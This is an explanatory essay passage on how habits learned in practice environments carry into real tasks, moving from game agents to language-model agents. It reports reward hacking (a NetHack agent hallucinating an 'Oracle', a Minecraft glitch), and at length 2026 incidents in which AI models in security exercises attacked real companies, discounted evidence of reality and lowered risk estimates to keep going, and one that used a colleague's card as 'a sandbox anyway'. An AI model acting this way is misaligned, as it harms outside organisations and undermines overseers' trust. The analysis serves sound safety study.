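The most direct remedy is to finish training in the real game, or as close to it as possible. OpenAI Five's gradual rule changes are an example, and the same approach works for the objective. Berner and colleagues first trained an agent with a discount factor that made it look about three minutes ahead, then continued training with longer horizons. The agents won more often with horizons of 6 to 12 minutes, which suggests that the short horizon was useful early in training but limited the agents once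 they were skilled.

Final training corrects a policy only if the agent tries something better. An agent that has learned to wait in nearly every game may rarely attack early, and may do it badly for lack of practice. It can stay stuck at a local optimum, as the 2025 Generals.io agent seems to have done. Practicing beforehand against enemies with different growth rates would give the agent experience of both early and late attacks, and final training could then adjust the timing.

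### What does each method need to know about the target?

| Method | What the designer needs | When a massing agent would keep massing |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | A range that includes the real rules, and their odds if the agent can't see them | No practice enemy grows, or too few do |
| Minimax regret | A range that includes the real rules, and a good estimate of the best return in each level | No practice enemy grows, or the estimate misses the value of an early attack |
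| SAMPLR | The real odds of whatever is hidden, and a simulator that can be set to an exact state | No practice enemy grows |
| Go-Explore | Saved games for the first stage, and realistic variation for the second | The enemy is passive in both stages |
| Final training in the target | Enough games in the target | The agent hardly ever tries an early attack |

Every method except final training depends on the designer realizing that the enemy's growth could vary. Minimax regret requires the least knowledge of the odds, since it needs only the range, but no method can choose a level that the practice game can't produce. Similarly, a level that reveals that the agent has learned the wrong goal is useful only if the reward in that level is correct.

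Playing the real game can reveal an omission from the practice game that nobody thought of, and it takes far fewer games to detect a large loss in performance than to train the agent to overcome it. A designer who has only a few hundred real games would therefore do better to use some of them early to find out what the practice game lacks than to save them all for the end.

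## Do language-model agents carry habits from practice tasks into real ones?

Companies now train language models to carry out tasks as well as write text. A model first learns to predict text from the internet, then practises by reinforcement learning in artificial environments. It might repair a program until the automatic tests pass, fill in forms on a mock website or help a simulated customer. Breaking a mock website harms nobody, so a model can pick up careless habits there without consequences. In 2026, several companies reported that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises that the testers had intended to be simulated. Practice may have contributed to this, but the models had also been given false information about where they were.

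### Automatic judges

Automatic checks, like game scores, can reward the wrong thing, and using language models doesn't remove the problem. Dharna and colleagues describe a NetHack agent that Klissarov and colleagues trained with rewards based on a language model's judgments of progress. Its task was to reach the Oracle, a character found between the fourth and ninth levels of the dungeon. The agent succeeded in 40% of games, more than any earlier method.

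Recordings showed that it was staying on the first level and looking for a yellow mould to eat. Eating the mould makes the player hallucinate, so every monster keeps changing its appearance, and often one next to the agent eventually looked like the Oracle. The program that checked for success couldn't tell the difference. Earlier agents had never found this trick, and the researchers suspect that the language model's rewards led theirs to explore more of the game. (The agent itself was not a language model.)

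Broad training on human play doesn't prevent such habits either. Baker and colleagues trained a Minecraft agent on a huge collection of online videos, then rewarded it for obtaining useful items. Through a glitch, the agent could make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it. The item was useless but still earned the reward, and the researchers think this is the main reason the agent never learned the steps towards making a pickaxe. An agent first trained only on the opening minutes of human games, where players craft these items properly, did not have this problem.

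A habit can also spread far beyond the cases that produced it. A team at OpenAI accidentally trained a language model too hard to score well on an automatic measure of positive sentiment. The model learned to steer the story to a wedding party from every opening the researchers tried, though all of these came from fiction.

### Simulated users

Developers often have a second language model play the user in practice conversations, because paying people to hold so many would be expensive. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compares such simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated users were more polite and asked more questions than the people did.

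That difference could teach an agent a bad habit. Suppose an agent sells train tickets, and a sale counts as a success only if the customer learns about the cancellation fee. The agent can explain the fee at the start, which puts off 8% of customers, or wait for the customer to ask. If 95% of simulated customers ask, waiting is the better policy in simulation, with a 95% success rate compared with 92% for explaining. If only 60% of real customers ask, the success rate for waiting drops to 60% while explaining stays at 92%, so the transfer loss is 32 percentage points.

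*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 22 general language models and two models trained to simulate users on coding and writing tasks. It found a large gap between simulated and real user behaviour, and the gap varied by model and by kind of behaviour. A combination of two simulators with different strengths matched real users more closely than either did alone, much as a varied set of partners helped agents in Overcooked.

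The simulated user may also grade the agent's work, so *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) separates errors in how simulated users behave from errors in how they judge task success and conversation quality. More realistic conversation would fix only the errors in behavior. All three papers are about how accurate simulated users are. Measuring the transfer loss would require training agents with simulated users and then testing those agents with people.

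### Security exercises that reached real systems

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reported that Claude models had gained access to three real organisations during such exercises. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic found a fourth case in August and analysed the incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September.

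| Model | What it did | How it described its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | A simulated internet |
| Internal research model | Broke into an outside system after its practice target shut down | A replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, in four runs | A real company that was part of the exercise |
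| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system after it accidentally made its own task impossible | Part of the exercise |

Google and Meta confirmed similar incidents. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May 2026. The fictional target in the test shared a name with a real firm, and Gemini stopped once it identified the systems as belonging to real companies. Google doesn't regard this as misalignment, according to *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (Xinhua, 2026). *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Meta blamed a configuration error that let its model reach the internet, where it exploited a weakness in another company's service.

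One testing company, Irregular, supplied the exercises in all of these cases, so the same faults in the exercises could have caused all of them. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how often models from different developers would do this elsewhere.

### Did the models misread the evidence?

In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure, because the models had been misinformed. In September it withdrew the claim that the models had simply believed they were in a simulation. It concluded instead that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued the task recklessly.

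The best evidence for this comes from showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of what the original had seen, separately from the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, whereas the original had clearly described only about 1% that way. For the internal research model, the figures were 66% and 31% during the period when it was checking whether the internet was real. Both models could recognise evidence that a system was real but interpreted it differently during a task.

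Some of this could be reasonable for a model that has practised mostly in simulations. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 of its tasks were simulated. After seeing a clue that is 100 times more likely on the real internet than in a simulation, it should still be about 91% sure that it is in a simulation. A second, independent clue of the same strength should make it about 91% sure that the internet is real. Mythos 5 saw far more than two clues, but they were not independent, because a perfect replica of the internet would produce all of them at once. The research model decided it was in a sealed replica of this kind.

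Even if Mythos 5 had had good reason to believe it was in a simulation, the attacks would not have been justified. Suppose finding the flag earns 1 point and attacking a real company loses 100. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the chance that the company is real is below about 1%. When Anthropic replayed part of the run and asked Mythos 5 to estimate this chance, it gave an estimate of 5%. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% instead of stopping. The 100-point penalty never arises in a practice exercise, just as there is no penalty for waiting in a game where the enemy never grows.

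Changing what Mythos 5 said about its surroundings did not reliably change what it did. In replays from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package, it said the target might be real in about 11% of runs. Stronger signs of a real system raised that share to 88%, but it went ahead with publishing in about 45% of runs either way. A false belief that the target was not real is therefore not enough to explain its behaviour.

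### The false briefing or the practice?

The false briefing clearly affected Mythos 5's behavior. When Anthropic added a line stating that the system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it. A correct briefing at the start might have prevented the incident.

But the briefing can't explain why models that all received it behaved differently. Anthropic gave other Claude models the Mythos 5 run up to the same decision, including the false briefing, and recorded whether they held back on the next turn. It also built a new simulated exercise with no legitimate solution and ran each model through it from the beginning.

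| Model | Held back at Mythos 5's decision | Took a severely harmful action in the new exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | About 85% | 33% |

The newer models were not better everywhere. Opus 5 almost never held back at a similar decision in the research model's run. Still, the models behaved very differently after an identical briefing, so the differences must come from the models, and therefore at least partly from how Anthropic trained them.

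The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately allowed internet access in its tests, which makes them another useful comparison. AISI's *Incident Report* says that some agents took sustained action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such action in 9 of 43 runs of Mythos 5. This kind of behaviour can therefore occur even when the internet connection is not accidental.

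Anthropic also searched its training records for this habit and found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and excused it by saying the environment was simulated. In one, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card because this was "a sandbox anyway". These episodes clustered in one group of computer-use tasks, some of which had flaws that made the intended solution unavailable. The model was right that the websites were fake. Anthropic suggests that so much simulated practice may make models more likely to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure.

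This is a plausible origin, but the records don't establish it. The behaviour became rarer as Mythos 5's training went on, which would be surprising if training consistently rewarded it. Anthropic found no single root cause.

Experiments that change the practice tasks are more informative. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 saved partway through training and trained it further with more tasks that teach limits, such as impossible tasks that reward only accepting failure. Its average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (least biased) to 10 (most biased), fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5 scored 4.1. Anthropic had left early versions of these tasks out of the released model's training, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and now calls leaving them out a mistake.

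Practice can also make an agent's behaviour worse. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 in environments that rewarded cheating, then gave it a simulated exercise that it could not complete honestly. It attacked a simulated outside organisation in 38% of runs. None of the eight ordinary models tested did so.

Practice can strengthen or weaken the tendency, and the false briefing created a situation in which it could appear. The briefing better explains why the models first mistook real systems for simulated ones, but it doesn't explain well why Mythos 5 continued despite so much contrary evidence. Practice may explain that better, though nobody has shown which part of Mythos 5's practice was responsible.

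Having no way to stop may also have contributed. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command didn't work. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with permission to give up without penalty, the model gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. An agent that can score only by finding the flag has no reason to give up unless stopping is also an acceptable result.

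### How far does the comparison with game agents go?

An agent trained only on CoinRun cannot know that the coin matters more than the end of the level. The usual remedy for a game agent is to add the missing fact to its practice tasks. That might not have been enough for Mythos 5, because it already had the knowledge it needed. It had learned about the world from a vast amount of text, and early in its run it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay".

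A designer can also tell a language model in words how the real task differs from practice, which would not stop a StarCraft agent from massing its army. In replays of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model used the real company's systems in about 69% of runs. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, since the model already accepted that it was. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the figure to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

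Instructions can become less effective as the model works. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Relying on a warning at the start of a run lasting hundreds of turns is therefore risky.

The hardest difference to handle is that a language model may recognise that it is being tested. Dharna and colleagues describe an early example from 2024, when Claude 3 Opus had to find a sentence about pizza toppings hidden among unrelated documents. It found the sentence and added that someone might have put it there to check whether it was paying attention.

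In every case of severe harm in Anthropic's simulated exercises, the model had described at least part of its surroundings as fake. People usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave better when it suspects a test. The model was right that its surroundings were at least partly fake, so these runs don't show what it would do to a real company. The newer models' lower rates of harm are also hard to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated.
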